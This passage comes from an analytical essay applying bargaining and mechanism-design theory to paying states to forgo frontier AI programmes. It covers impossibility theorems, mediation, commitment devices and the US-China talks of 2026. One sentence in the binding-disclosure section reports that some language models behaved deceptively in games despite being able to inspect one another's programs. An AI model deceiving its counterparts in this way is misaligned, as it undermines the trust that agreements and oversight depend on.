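A better procedure can therefore raise the gains from 75 to 84 per cent here, and hidden information accounts for the remaining 16 per cent. The fixed price does better than one might expect. More generally, McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that it loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. The broker does worst because it makes money only from the gap between the two sides' prices, and that gap rules out every deal worth less than 0.5. A payer and a candidate therefore have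 reason to be wary of an intermediary that earns a margin.

### How far governments fit the theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite let each side refuse to take part before it learns the terms. A sovereign state can also refuse afterwards, which strengthens their negative result, because a procedure that fails when the parties have one chance to leave will also fail when they have several. Compulsion would help, since earlier work they cite found procedures that achieve every worthwhile deal without a subsidy, but only if some parties join expecting to lose. A government can force companies to join on those terms but can't itself be forced to.

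The freedom to resume talks also causes problems. After the failed round above, with an asking price of 0.58 and a bid of 0.55, each side can work out the other's true value and see that they missed a deal that would have benefited both. They would naturally resume talks, but if both expect this, they have less reason to bid generously in the first place. Longer haggling cannot beat the 84 per cent ceiling, which covers every procedure, and it may well do worse.

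The impossibility theorem's other conditions are easier to escape. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal. The impossibility returns once values in between have even a small probability, so models with only two types of state can make agreement look easier than it is. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if wealth affects their choices strongly enough. We don't know whether governments bargaining over frontier AI are that cautious. The paper also cites several proofs that trade becomes nearly efficient with many buyers and sellers, but this helps little when only a handful of states could build frontier AI.

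A subsidy is still possible in principle. The obvious donors are other countries that fear a new frontier programme, but each would rather the others paid, and so has its own reason to understate its concern.

### When everyone knows a deal is worthwhile

The theorem does not apply if the ranges don't overlap. In the earlier example, restraint is worth 100 to the payer and no candidate's price exceeds 80, so any fixed price between 80 and 100 always produces a deal, though the payer overpays most candidates.

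A payer that can set its own offer chooses 50 instead, because that earns it more on average even though some candidates refuse. The procedure therefore causes these failures, but the payer profits from it and has no reason to give it up unless the candidates can force it to.

War resembles this case more than it resembles ordinary trade. Because fighting always brings losses, both governments know that some settlement would be better for them than war. Whether a fair fixed settlement would always keep the peace depends on what information the governments are hiding.

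### Why hidden capability is harder to deal with

Someone selling a used car may be hiding an urgent need for money or a fault in the engine. The need for money affects only the lowest price the seller will accept, while the fault also affects what the car is worth to the buyer. Economists call the first case private values and the second interdependent values.

A state's resolve mostly affects what war is worth to that state, while its capability affects what war is worth to both sides. If state B dreads war less than state A thought, B will hold out for more, but A's own prospects in a war are the same as before. If B's army is better than A thought, war is worth more to B and less to A. Fey and Ramsay illustrate the difference with two historical cases. In the 1930s, the British Foreign Office knew a good deal about German armaments but not how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli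 War, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

A fixed price can fail when capability is hidden, even if everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. Suppose a candidate's chance of building a frontier system is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 100 per cent, and only the candidate knows it. The lowest price it would accept to stop is that percentage minus 20, and stopping it is worth the percentage plus 10 to the payer. A candidate with a 50 per cent chance would therefore accept 30, and stopping it is worth 60 to the payer. The gap is 30 for every candidate, so there is always a price that would benefit both sides.

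To stop every candidate, the payer would have to offer 80, the least that a candidate certain to succeed would accept. But the average candidate has a 60 per cent chance of success, and stopping it is worth only 70, so the payer would lose 10 on average and will not make the offer. A better procedure can't avoid this loss and still guarantee a deal, because it would have to pay every type the same amount. Otherwise, candidates would claim to be whichever type is paid most. The payer can offer at most 60 without losing money on average, and candidates with a better than 80 per cent chance of success, which it most wants to stop, would refuse that.

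### What Fey and Ramsay prove about war

Fey and Ramsay use the revelation principle to establish which kinds of private information need not lead to war under some negotiating procedure. They consider only voluntary agreements. Each state must always have a move that leads either to war or to terms it likes at least as much as war, and it can reject terms after seeing them and inferring what they reveal about its opponent.

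Suppose both states know the odds of victory, and the only private information is each state's own cost of war. Fey and Ramsay prove that some procedure with voluntary agreements then prevents war, whatever those costs are. For example, an arbitrator could propose giving each state a share equal to its chance of winning. War would give each state the same share on average, minus its cost of fighting, so neither would prefer war, however low its cost.

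They also prove that if the cost of war can be as low as zero, a procedure that always avoids war must give every type of a state the same expected share, equal to the state's chance of winning. Resolved types can therefore expect to do better than others only if there is some risk of war.

In the numerical version of Fearon's game, A demands 0.9 of the territory and runs a 40 per cent risk of war, although every type of B would accept an even split. If an arbitrator allowed only the even split to be proposed, B's private information would not lead to war. But A would refuse to appoint an arbitrator, because it expects 0.66 from making its own demand and would get only 0.5 from the even split.

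Now suppose both know the costs of war, c_1 and c_2, and each has private information about its own strength. Let W_1 be the chance of victory that the strongest type of state 1 expects, knowing its own strength but only the range and likelihood of its opponent's. Let W_2 be the same for the strongest type of state 2. Fey and Ramsay's result comes to this. If

c_1 + c_2 < W_1 + W_2 − 1

then no procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace. If the combined costs are equal to the right-hand side or larger, some procedure can.

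For example, suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, the strongest type of each expects to win 70 per cent of the time, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15. The strongest types will not accept less than 0.55. A procedure that always keeps the peace has to give every type of a state the same expected share, because a weak type would otherwise pretend to be strong. It must therefore give each side at least 0.55, which adds up to 1.1, more than there is to divide. If the two strongest types met, each would win about half the time and both would prefer an even split to war, but neither knows whom it is facing.

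An outside power could close the gap by adding 0.1 to the prize. Fey and Ramsay point out that the subsidy needed can approach the prize's full value when the costs of war are low.

The procedure still matters in some cases. Suppose A's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, and only B knows the figure. The outcome depends on the combined cost of war.

| Combined cost of war | A makes one final demand | Best possible procedure |
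|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Some risk of war | Some risk of war |
| From 0.2 to just under 0.4 | Some risk of war | Always peaceful |
| 0.4 or more | Always peaceful | Always peaceful |

If war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.15, for instance, A's final demand may lead to war, but both sides would accept a mediator's proposal to give A 0.4. If war would reduce each side's payoff by only 0.05, no proposal is certain to succeed.

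These theorems are about whether a procedure can guarantee peace, but a government might be content with one that nearly always works. Whether peace can be guaranteed depends on the strongest types, however rare they are, so the remaining risk of war could be very small. Fearon also found much better evidence that governments misjudge one another's resolve than that they misjudge capability. Private information about capability, which is harder to make harmless, may therefore also be the rarer cause of war.

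### What a mediator can add

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, find that a mediator who cannot enforce terms can, by keeping secrets, prevent war exactly as well as an arbitrator who can impose them.

In their model, two states dispute a prize and each is either strong or weak. For example, the prize might be worth 100, of which war would destroy 20. Equally matched states each expect 40 from a war, while a strong state expects 70 against a weak one, which expects 10. Each state has a 60 per cent chance of being strong. A strong state therefore expects 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52 from fighting an unknown opponent, and will not accept an even split, which would give it 50.

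If neither state reveals anything, the risk of war is at least 60 per cent. If they instead declare their strength to each other at a conference, the risk falls to 30 per cent. The conference has to break up five times in six when both claim to be strong, because otherwise weak states would claim to be strong too. A mediator who hears the claims in private can reduce the risk to 20 per cent.

| What the states tell the mediator | What the mediator does |
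|---|---|
| Both are weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One is strong and one is weak | Proposes 70–30 two times in three, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both are strong | Proposes 50–50 four times in nine, and otherwise quits, which leads to war |

A strong state that hears a proposal of 50–50 cannot tell whether its opponent is weak. The chance is one in three, so war is worth (1/3 × 70) + (2/3 × 40) = 50, and accepting is no worse than fighting. If the strong state knew its opponent was weak, it would fight, because war would be worth 70. A weak state loses less by admitting its weakness to a mediator who may keep it secret, so the mediator needs to threaten war less often to get an honest answer.

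An arbitrator would give a strong state 63.3 against a weak one every time. A strong state that was free to leave would reject this, because it could get 70 by fighting. The mediator instead proposes 70 sometimes and 50 other times, which also averages 63.3, and the strong state accepts whichever proposal it receives.

With these payoffs, a mediator does better than direct talks only if the chance that a state is strong lies between one half and two thirds. Below that range, direct talks do just as well, and above it, both sides accept an even split anyway. The range is wider when war is more destructive. Hörner and colleagues note that earlier work by Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in private shuttle diplomacy over direct talks when states are hiding only their costs.

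The mediator must also be willing to quit when both sides claim to be strong, knowing that war will follow even though both would have accepted a 50–50 split. Few diplomats would find that easy. If the parties expect the mediator to make one more attempt, weak states can safely bluff. Hörner and colleagues cite evidence that mediators and disputants often see the value of being ready to quit, but in their analysis a mediator who cannot commit to quitting is no more effective than direct talks. They also assume that the mediator has no stake in the outcome. About 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001 had a mediator, and single states made up less than a third of those mediators, so the assumption is reasonable for many disputes. It would be harder to meet in frontier AI, because most powerful governments have an interest in who builds it.

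### Binding disclosure

All these limits exist because states can lie. If a state could prove its type, a procedure would not have to reward it for honesty. But proof can expose the state to attack, as it would have exposed Japan if Japan had shown Russia its war plan in 1904.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) models this problem with two countries on the verge of war. Country 2 may be strong or weak, and it has a vulnerable site in one of two places. Inspectors measuring its strength would also discover the site, and country 1 could then attack it. So a strong country 2 may refuse inspection and end up at war.

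Suppose the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and a strong country 2 would win 70 per cent of the time. War is then worth 60 to country 2 and 20 to country 1, and a 70–30 split would leave each 10 better off than war. Country 2 could safely prove its strength if country 1 had already bound itself to accept that split and leave the site alone.

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this by letting each party choose a device that acts for it. The device checks the other party's device before disclosing anything, and discloses only to one that will disclose in return and keep to the agreed deal. Otherwise, it discloses nothing to that party and punishes it. They prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome in which every type expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. The devices can sustain every efficient outcome that meets this condition,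 even where Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would rule out efficiency. The theorem no longer applies because a party cannot pretend to be another type.

DiGiovanni and Clifton have in mind computer programs that could read one another's code. Two programs that each check what the other will do before acting could go on checking forever, so they give each program a small chance of cooperating without checking. This ends the loop but lets a program that cheats gain slightly. Reading a program's code might also reveal the secret that the program is meant to protect, so they suggest placing copies of both programs in a sealed environment that deletes its contents if either copy tries to pass on something it should not.

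For governments, the difficulty is making the device binding. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems have the transparency and powers of commitment that their model requires. A state cannot unlearn the location of a rival's vulnerable site. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the general problem, that parties cannot credibly promise not to exploit information once they have it. A sovereign state can also switch off its device or ignore it, so the problem becomes one of broken promises rather than hidden information. Better software may not be enough either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which some language models behaved deceptively in games even though they could inspect one another's programs.

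Even with perfectly binding devices, the parties would still have to choose among many efficient deals. In the example, country 2 would want its device to accept nothing below 75, and country 1 would want its device to concede nothing above 65. Both countries would prefer a deal at either figure to war, but devices with those settings would disclose nothing to each other.

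## What the theory predicts for paid restraint in frontier AI

Researchers have suggested several ways to reward states for holding back on AI, but have written much less about what those states would hide while negotiating.

### What researchers have proposed

Most proposals offer a share of AI's benefits rather than a price for giving up a programme. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list three things that leading states could share: resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; and money, such as part of AI companies' profits. They suggest that a leading state could promise these benefits to states behind the frontier to keep them from risky development of their own. If the promise is credible, a state may gain more by cutting its AI investment and taking the benefits than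 by entering a race. But they warn that sharing AI technology could backfire, because the state that receives it may come close enough to the frontier to think that racing is worthwhile.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use such benefits strategically, extends the idea to competitors. The United States could give a rival narrow AI systems that mainly help with defence. In return, the rival would credibly commit to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American models. According to the essay, ordinary benefits are unlikely to persuade a state to give up a whole national programme. For that, the United States might have to share power, for instance by giving the other state some control over the most advanced American models.

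Other researchers would make access to AI technology depend on joining an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states that comply with international safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. States could not avoid this for long by stockpiling chips, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within months or years. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews further incentives, including a joint research laboratory and a rule that certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty in which the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would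 encourage other countries to join by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions if those incentives were not enough.

Bargaining theory suggests that a government gains nothing by exaggerating its AI ambitions if every member gets the same benefits, because a government with no AI plans gets the same chips. But the payer then spends money on many states that would never have built a frontier system, and the benefits may be too small to persuade the few that would. A negotiated price can be high enough to persuade those few, but it also rewards any government that can convince the payer that it is one of them.

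Benefits are a weaker incentive for restraint if the candidate would get them anyway. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in most countries can already use the leading AI systems, and that American officials want to spread American AI abroad to counter their rivals' influence. Suppose access is worth 30 to a candidate, which could get 25 of that on the open market. Offering access in return for restraint then adds only 5.

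### Diplomacy in 2026

The United States and China spent 2026 discussing guardrails rather than payments. Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, and by September the licensed chips had still not shipped (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). That month, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

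They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum would be. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broad agenda, with tariff reductions covering about $60 billion, farm purchases, rare earths and oil shipments. These could be traded for limits on AI development, but the reported terms do not tie any of them to such limits. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. A payer might do this to make refusal more painful, but the United States already had other reasons to restrict chips, so the timing is weak evidence of that motive.

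Britain wants the G20 countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), an announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain is also offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which would help a government oversee frontier AI but would not reward it for forgoing the technology.

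Nobody has been able to test bargaining theory on a working scheme of paid restraint in frontier AI, so its predictions are inferences from models of war, trade and nuclear weapons. They vary with the kind of state the payer approaches.

### A near rival of the leader

If the United States is the payer, China is the obvious near rival. Outsiders can try the models that Chinese companies release, but not the ones those companies keep private. Outsiders also cannot see how much the Chinese government fears a catastrophe. This fear may affect its price more than anything else, because a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would want little compensation for not building one.

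In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the two countries as a series of games. In the simplest, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The prospect of "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse. When Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse and misalignment, cooperation against proliferation becomes possible. A rival's fear of catastrophe may therefore make a deal possible. But a rival that admits this fear can expect a lower offer, so it has good reason to hide it.

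A near rival could misstate its capability in either direction. Suppose a payer would give it 40 if it seemed far behind and 70 if it seemed close to the frontier. But if it seemed close, the payer might tighten chip controls instead of paying, leaving the rival with a loss of 10. The rival does better by exaggerating its progress if the chance of tighter controls is below 37.5 per cent, and by hiding its progress if the chance is higher. An observer who doesn't know how likely the rival thinks tighter controls are can't tell whether its public claims are too high or too low.

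The payer also has private information. It will understate its fear of the rival's programme, because a rival that knew of this fear could demand more. It also knows better than anyone what it would do with an unchallenged lead. Patell and Guest reverse Fearon's signalling game to study this problem. In their version, the leading state tries to show that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate the other state's sovereignty, and only the leading state knows whether this is true.

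Paying a near rival to stop makes such an advantage more likely, so the rival's price depends on what it believes about the leader's private intentions. Suppose the rival would stop for 40 if it trusted the leader completely, but it sees a 30 per cent chance that the leader would use its advantage to do it 200 of harm. Its price is then 40 + 60 = 100. A well-meaning leader willing to pay only 80 would fail to get a deal, and merely stating its good intentions would not change that.

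Inspections could settle some of these questions, but close rivals have the most to lose from being inspected. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state may prefer an arms race to verification so thorough that it could expose security secrets.

The payment could even go the other way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the state behind could offer concessions to a leader that is not interested in a treaty. In that analysis, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race might still join a treaty on equal terms, depending on how much it values winning and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. A leader that hopes for concessions therefore gains by sounding confident of winning and unworried about catastrophe. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also said that he opposed strong regulation meant to suppress superintelligence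 and would not allow it. A government might say this to hold out for better terms or simply because it dislikes regulation.

### A state with money and chips but no frontier model

Belfield gives the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples of large importers of advanced chips that did not yet have effective rules for frontier AI in 2024. Dennis and colleagues say that companies in the Emirates, France and Canada were pursuing frontier capabilities in early 2025. Such a state would struggle to hide its data centres but could hide their purpose, because it could use the same building to train its own frontier model or to rent computing power to foreign companies.

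This kind of state gains by exaggerating its interest in training a model when it deals with a payer, and by presenting itself as a harmless customer when it deals with a government deciding whether to let it buy chips. The United States would often be both the payer and that government, so a state that exaggerated its ambitions to get a better price might lose the chips it needed to pursue them. Belfield's agreement would strengthen this conflict, because a state that failed to comply could no longer import the latest chips. A rich state may therefore be less able to bluff than its spending suggests.

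Data centres are also a weaker signal than their cost implies. Suppose one costs 20 to build and would earn 17 from ordinary customers. A government that doesn't intend to train a frontier model would lose only 3 by building it, so the bluff is worthwhile if it raises a payer's offer by 10. Payers would learn more from spending that has little other use, such as years of salaries for researchers working on a model nobody has ordered.

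The payer will hide how much it worries that the state will turn to someone else. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China is courting other countries with open-source AI. A candidate that can get capable models from Beijing has a better alternative to an American offer, and will describe that alternative as favorably as it can. The United States would want to seem indifferent and to hide how reluctant it is to cut off chips, since its own companies would lose the sales.

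### A state with only a plan

Some governments may announce a national frontier model before they have the chips or researchers to build one. Such a government can hide little except its intentions, and it has a strong incentive to overstate them. Unlike a near rival, it has no valuable programme to protect from sabotage by looking weak.

The payer has to multiply the harm a programme would do by the probability that the programme is real, as in the nuclear bargains. If a successful programme would do the payer 100 units of harm and the chance of success is 2 per cent, restraint is worth at most 2 units to the payer. That might cover training courses or cheap access to existing models, but not much else. For example, the American Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for developing countries, though not as a payment for restraint, which would come to $1 million each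 for 100 countries.

Restraint by these states would become more valuable if the leaders paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause globally. Each remaining state could then undo a valuable pause, so it could ask for more in return for restraint. The payer would have reason to hide how much its own pause depended on these states, or to settle terms with them before announcing it.

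Their draft treaty would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility. A state outside the treaty could not build a frontier system with 17 chips, but it could become a problem for the members for little money. Sanctions seem a more likely response than payment, though a government that wanted attention might take the risk.

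### What should happen once someone pays

If a payer began to buy restraint and the theory's assumptions held, five patterns should follow. The table pairs each with something researchers might observe if the theory were wrong.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| National AI strategies hardly change what payers offer | States with ambitious strategies get better offers than similar states before spending anything |
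| States build some visible data centres partly to trade them away | States eligible for payment build no more, and no more visibly, than ineligible ones |
| Payers that fear a catastrophe overpay rather than risk a refusal | The most fearful payers make low offers and accept refusals |
| Generous prices attract new claimants | No more states claim frontier ambitions after a generous deal than before |
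| Payers refuse some good deals to deter later demands | Payers refuse no more often when they expect many candidates than when they expect one |

A national strategy is cheap talk if it commits no money. Once it has a budget, it is partly a costly signal, so a fair test would have to use offers made between the announcement and the spending. Strategies could still influence what kind of benefit a payer offers, since governments have less reason to lie about which kind they want.

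A government can want a data centre for ordinary commercial reasons and still make it somewhat larger, or start it somewhat earlier, because it might be paid for restraint. Inspections could encourage this, as they encourage some harmless states to build weapons in Benson and Wen's nuclear model. A state that wants to sell its restraint should also build in view of satellites. A state that puts its largest cluster underground is more likely to be worried about sabotage than trying to sell restraint.

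A payer's offer depends on how much harm it expects a programme to cause. Under the rule for a single final offer, it offers half of what restraint is worth to it, up to the highest price any candidate might have. Suppose prices are again spread evenly from 0 to 80, and a catastrophe would cost the payer 4,000. If the payer thinks a programme has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, restraint is worth 40 to it, so it offers 20 and three-quarters of candidates refuse. If it thinks the chance is 5 per cent, restraint is worth 200, so it offers 80. Every candidate accepts, but the offer is twice the average candidate's price.

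This puts a government that campaigns about the dangers of AI in an awkward position. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has warned publicly of a "dangerous tipping point", and it is hard to see how he could rally other countries without such warnings. But if Britain ever tried to buy restraint, the candidates for payment would have heard the warnings too, and would ask for more in any real negotiation. This prediction applies only where sanctions or sabotage would cost the government more than the price of restraint, since a frightened government might otherwise turn to those instead.

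Generous payments for restraint attract states that would not have built frontier systems, because posing as a serious developer costs less than the payment. Suppose two states really would build such systems, each would cause the payer 60 in harm, and each would stop for a payment of 20. Other states can look as serious by spending 12, so they gain 8 if they pose and collect the same payment.

| States that only pose | Total paid | Harm prevented | Payer's net gain |
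|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 6 | 160 | 120 | −40 |

If more than four states were posing, the payer would do better to pay nobody, and the two serious states would go ahead. Cutting the price below 20 would not help, because the serious states would be the first to refuse. The payer could instead demand evidence that would cost a posing state more than 20 to produce. Researchers testing this prediction would have to allow for AI becoming cheaper, which would increase the number of ambitious states even without payments. They could do this by comparing states that might qualify for payment with states that could not.

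A payer may also refuse a deal that is good on its own because accepting it would raise the price of later ones. Suppose restraint by each of several states is worth 80 to the payer, and the first state asks for 50. Accepting gains the payer 30. But if the other states would have settled for 30 and will ask for 50 once they see the first deal, accepting also costs the payer an extra 20 for each of them. The payer should still accept if one other state is waiting, but should refuse if there are two, provided that refusing keeps the later prices at 30. A payer might avoid this choice by hiding the price inside a trade agreement or an aid programme, which would make the payments hard for researchers to find.

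The theory predicts overpaying or refusing depending on how much harm the payer fears. If the payer expects only lost exports or a stronger competitor, it can refuse and let the programme continue, to discourage others from demanding payment. It can't do that if it fears the programme could cause a worldwide disaster, so the theory predicts that it will overpay. As with Fearon's war game, researchers would have to measure the payer's fear before looking at the outcome.

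### Ambition without a bluff

Economic growth, prestige and some independence from foreign suppliers are good enough reasons for many governments to announce a national AI model, and these governments would be surprised to hear that their plans might be bargaining positions. Dennis and colleagues describe why a country might want its own model. If it comes to rely on AI systems that other countries control, those countries could extract concessions from it, as oil producers can. Accepting benefits in return for restraint could make this worse, because the terms might forbid the country to develop competing models, leaving it more vulnerable than before if the payer later withdrew.

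A government with these worries would publish an ambitious strategy, build data centres and reject a payment, all without misstating anything, so it would look much like a government holding out for a larger payment.

The objection is very strong for the plans that governments have today. They made those plans when nobody was visibly offering to pay for restraint, so probably few wrote them to collect a payment. But payments could still change governments' ambitions. A real desire for independence raises the price at which a state would stop, and once money is available, governments that care little about independence can claim the same desire.

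Researchers could therefore use today's plans as a baseline, recording what each state has announced and spent before any payer makes an offer and checking again afterwards. Bluffing would be a likely explanation if ambitions rose mainly among the states that could expect payment, while growth and prestige would better explain a rise across all states.

What a state does after talks fail would also help show whether it was bluffing. A government that wants a frontier model for its own sake should keep developing one, while a government that was bluffing has little reason to keep spending. A single case would prove little, since a sincere government can run out of money and a bluffing one may continue for a while to protect its reputation.

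A payer could also learn something about a state by offering it a choice of benefits. Suppose one state mainly wants growth and would stop for 10, while another wants independence and would stop only for 70. The figures show what two benefits might be worth to each state.

| Benefit | Worth to the state that wants growth | Worth to the state that wants independence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored access to the leader's models | 30 | 5 |
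| A share of control over those models | 20 | 75 |

The state that wants growth chooses access, and the state that wants independence chooses control. Both stop, and each reveals its motive because neither gains by imitating the other. A cash offer could not reveal their motives, because both states would take the 70 that the state seeking independence requires.

The method works only if the payer knows roughly what each kind of state values. The payer must also be willing to share control of its best models, which *Sharing the AI Windfall* treats as a more consequential concession than sharing ordinary benefits.

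## When states do not know what their own AI programmes can do

In nearly all the models so far, each party knows its own private information. State B knows how much a war would harm it, and a candidate state knows its chance of building a frontier system. A government can probably judge how much it dreads a war, but it will find an AI programme much harder to judge, because nobody has yet built the system the programme is meant to produce.

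Governments running the first nuclear programmes did not know what those programmes could achieve either. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 44 tons to one pound. A government that wanted to be paid to give up its bomb programme in 1940 could not have worked out what the programme was worth, even if it meant to ask an honest price.

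### A deal that fails although nobody lies

Suppose a candidate state believes it has a 60 per cent chance of building a system worth 100 to it. Leaving aside the programme's costs and any sanctions, it asks for 60 to stop. The payer thinks a successful programme would cause it 150 of harm but puts the chance of success at 20 per cent, so it offers at most 30. The talks fail even though both governments have said exactly what they think. If both had put the chance at 40 per cent, any price between 40 and 60 would have suited them.

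The two estimates may differ because one side has evidence that the other lacks (private information) or because the two sides have drawn different conclusions from the same evidence (honest disagreement). If neither side knows much and both settle on 40 per cent (shared ignorance), they can still make a deal, but they may be badly wrong and will never find out, because the programme stops.

| | Candidate's estimate | Payer's estimate | Candidate asks for | Payer offers up to | Prices that suit both |
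|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ignorance | 40% | 40% | 40 | 60 | 40 to 60 |
| Candidate more optimistic | 60% | 20% | 60 | 30 | None |
| Payer more impressed | 20% | 60% | 20 | 90 | 20 to 90 |

With these values, a deal is possible if the candidate's estimate is no more than one and a half times the payer's. Disagreement can therefore prevent a deal only when the candidate is more optimistic than the payer. If the payer is alarmed by a programme that its builders doubt, the two sides will easily find a deal, although the payer may pay far too much.

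### Whether rational governments can disagree

Fearon relies on Harsanyi's principle that rational people with the same information should reach the same belief. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann extended this idea. He proved that if two rational people start from the same beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, so the two cannot "agree to disagree". Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Fearon points out that other scholars have applied this result to two states' estimates of who would win a war.

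Suppose the candidate and the payer both began by giving the programme a 50 per cent chance of success. The candidate then ran a test whose result was one and a half times as likely if the programme would succeed as if it would fail, which raised its estimate to 60 per cent. The payer's spies found a problem that was four times as likely if the programme would fail as if it would succeed, which lowered the payer's estimate to 20 per cent. If the two findings are independent, the combined odds of success are 1.5 × 1/4 = 3/8, or a 27 per cent chance. The candidate would then ask for 27 and the payer would offer up to 41.

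If each side knew what kinds of finding the other might have made, and believed the other's stated estimate, it could infer the finding from the estimate without seeing the evidence. But the candidate would gain by quoting a high estimate and the payer by quoting a low one, so neither has reason to believe the other. A deal can therefore fail even when both sides are honest, because neither can tell an honest estimate from a bluff.

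Fearon considers three reasons why governments might disagree about who would win a war. Leaders may get carried away, for instance by believing that their own soldiers are braver. They may have private information. Or the world may be so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions about what a new technology or tactic will do. Under his strict definition of rationality, only private information explains how rational governments could disagree. He treats disagreement caused by complexity as a result of bounded rationality, meaning limits on how well people can reason.

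Bounded rationality may matter more than Fearon's theory suggests. He knew of no clear case of a government lowering its estimate of its chances of victory because an opponent stood firm, and he took this as a sign that bounded rationality might cause more disagreements about power than private information does. Leaders often revise their views of an opponent's resolve, even though states that don't want to fight can also stand firm. So the fact that weak states can stand firm is not enough to explain why leaders don't revise their estimates of power.

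If governments treat AI the same way, a payer whose offer is refused will conclude that the candidate badly wants a frontier system, not that the candidate's programme is better than the payer thought. In the example, the payer's estimate would stay at 20 per cent and its highest offer at 30, however often the candidate refused.

Harsanyi's and Aumann's arguments also require both sides to hold the same beliefs before they see any evidence. This is reasonable for dice, but states have no long record of building frontier AI from which everyone could take the same starting point. Suppose the candidate starts at 33 per cent and the payer at 8 per cent. Both see the same test result, which is three times as likely if the programme will succeed as if it will fail. The candidate's estimate rises to 60 per cent and the payer's to 20. Neither has made a mistake or hidden anything. Two more such results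 would raise the estimates to 93 and 69 per cent. A deal would then be possible, but only at a price above 93.

### Where ignorance makes a deal easier

If a candidate knows no more about its programme's capability than the payer does, it has no private information to hide. In the earlier example, only the candidate knew its chance of success, which could be anything from 20 to 100 per cent, and no procedure could stop every candidate. If the candidate doesn't know its chance either, it has to go by the average, 60 per cent. With the same values as before, it will accept 40, and the payer will give up to 70.

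This uncertainty gives the payer a reason to negotiate before the candidate's own scientists find out how well they are doing. The candidate would rather wait, because the programme is worth more to it if it can see results first and stop if they are poor than if it must value the programme today.

Waiting or sharing evidence may not end an honest disagreement, but a payer and a candidate could make a deal that works like a bet. Suppose a company elsewhere is following nearly the same approach as the candidate's programme, so that its success would show that the programme would have worked. The payer promises the candidate 120 if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. The candidate, who puts the chance of success at 60 per cent, expects to receive 72 and would have accepted 60. The payer, who puts it at 20 per cent, expects to pay 24 and would have paid up to 30. Any promise between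 100 and 150 suits both, whatever their estimates, provided both estimates are above zero.

The arrangement would be hard to set up in practice. It needs another programme similar enough to stand in for the abandoned one, and the candidate has to trust the payer to hand over 120 just when the candidate has learned that it gave up something valuable.

### What outsiders can count

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI programme to measure from outside. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI. They counted the cooling units on the buildings, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers inside could use. They left out a group of buildings with few cooling towers,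 because power-hungry AI servers need heavy cooling. Blurred fans and what looked like water vapour suggested that some of the other buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

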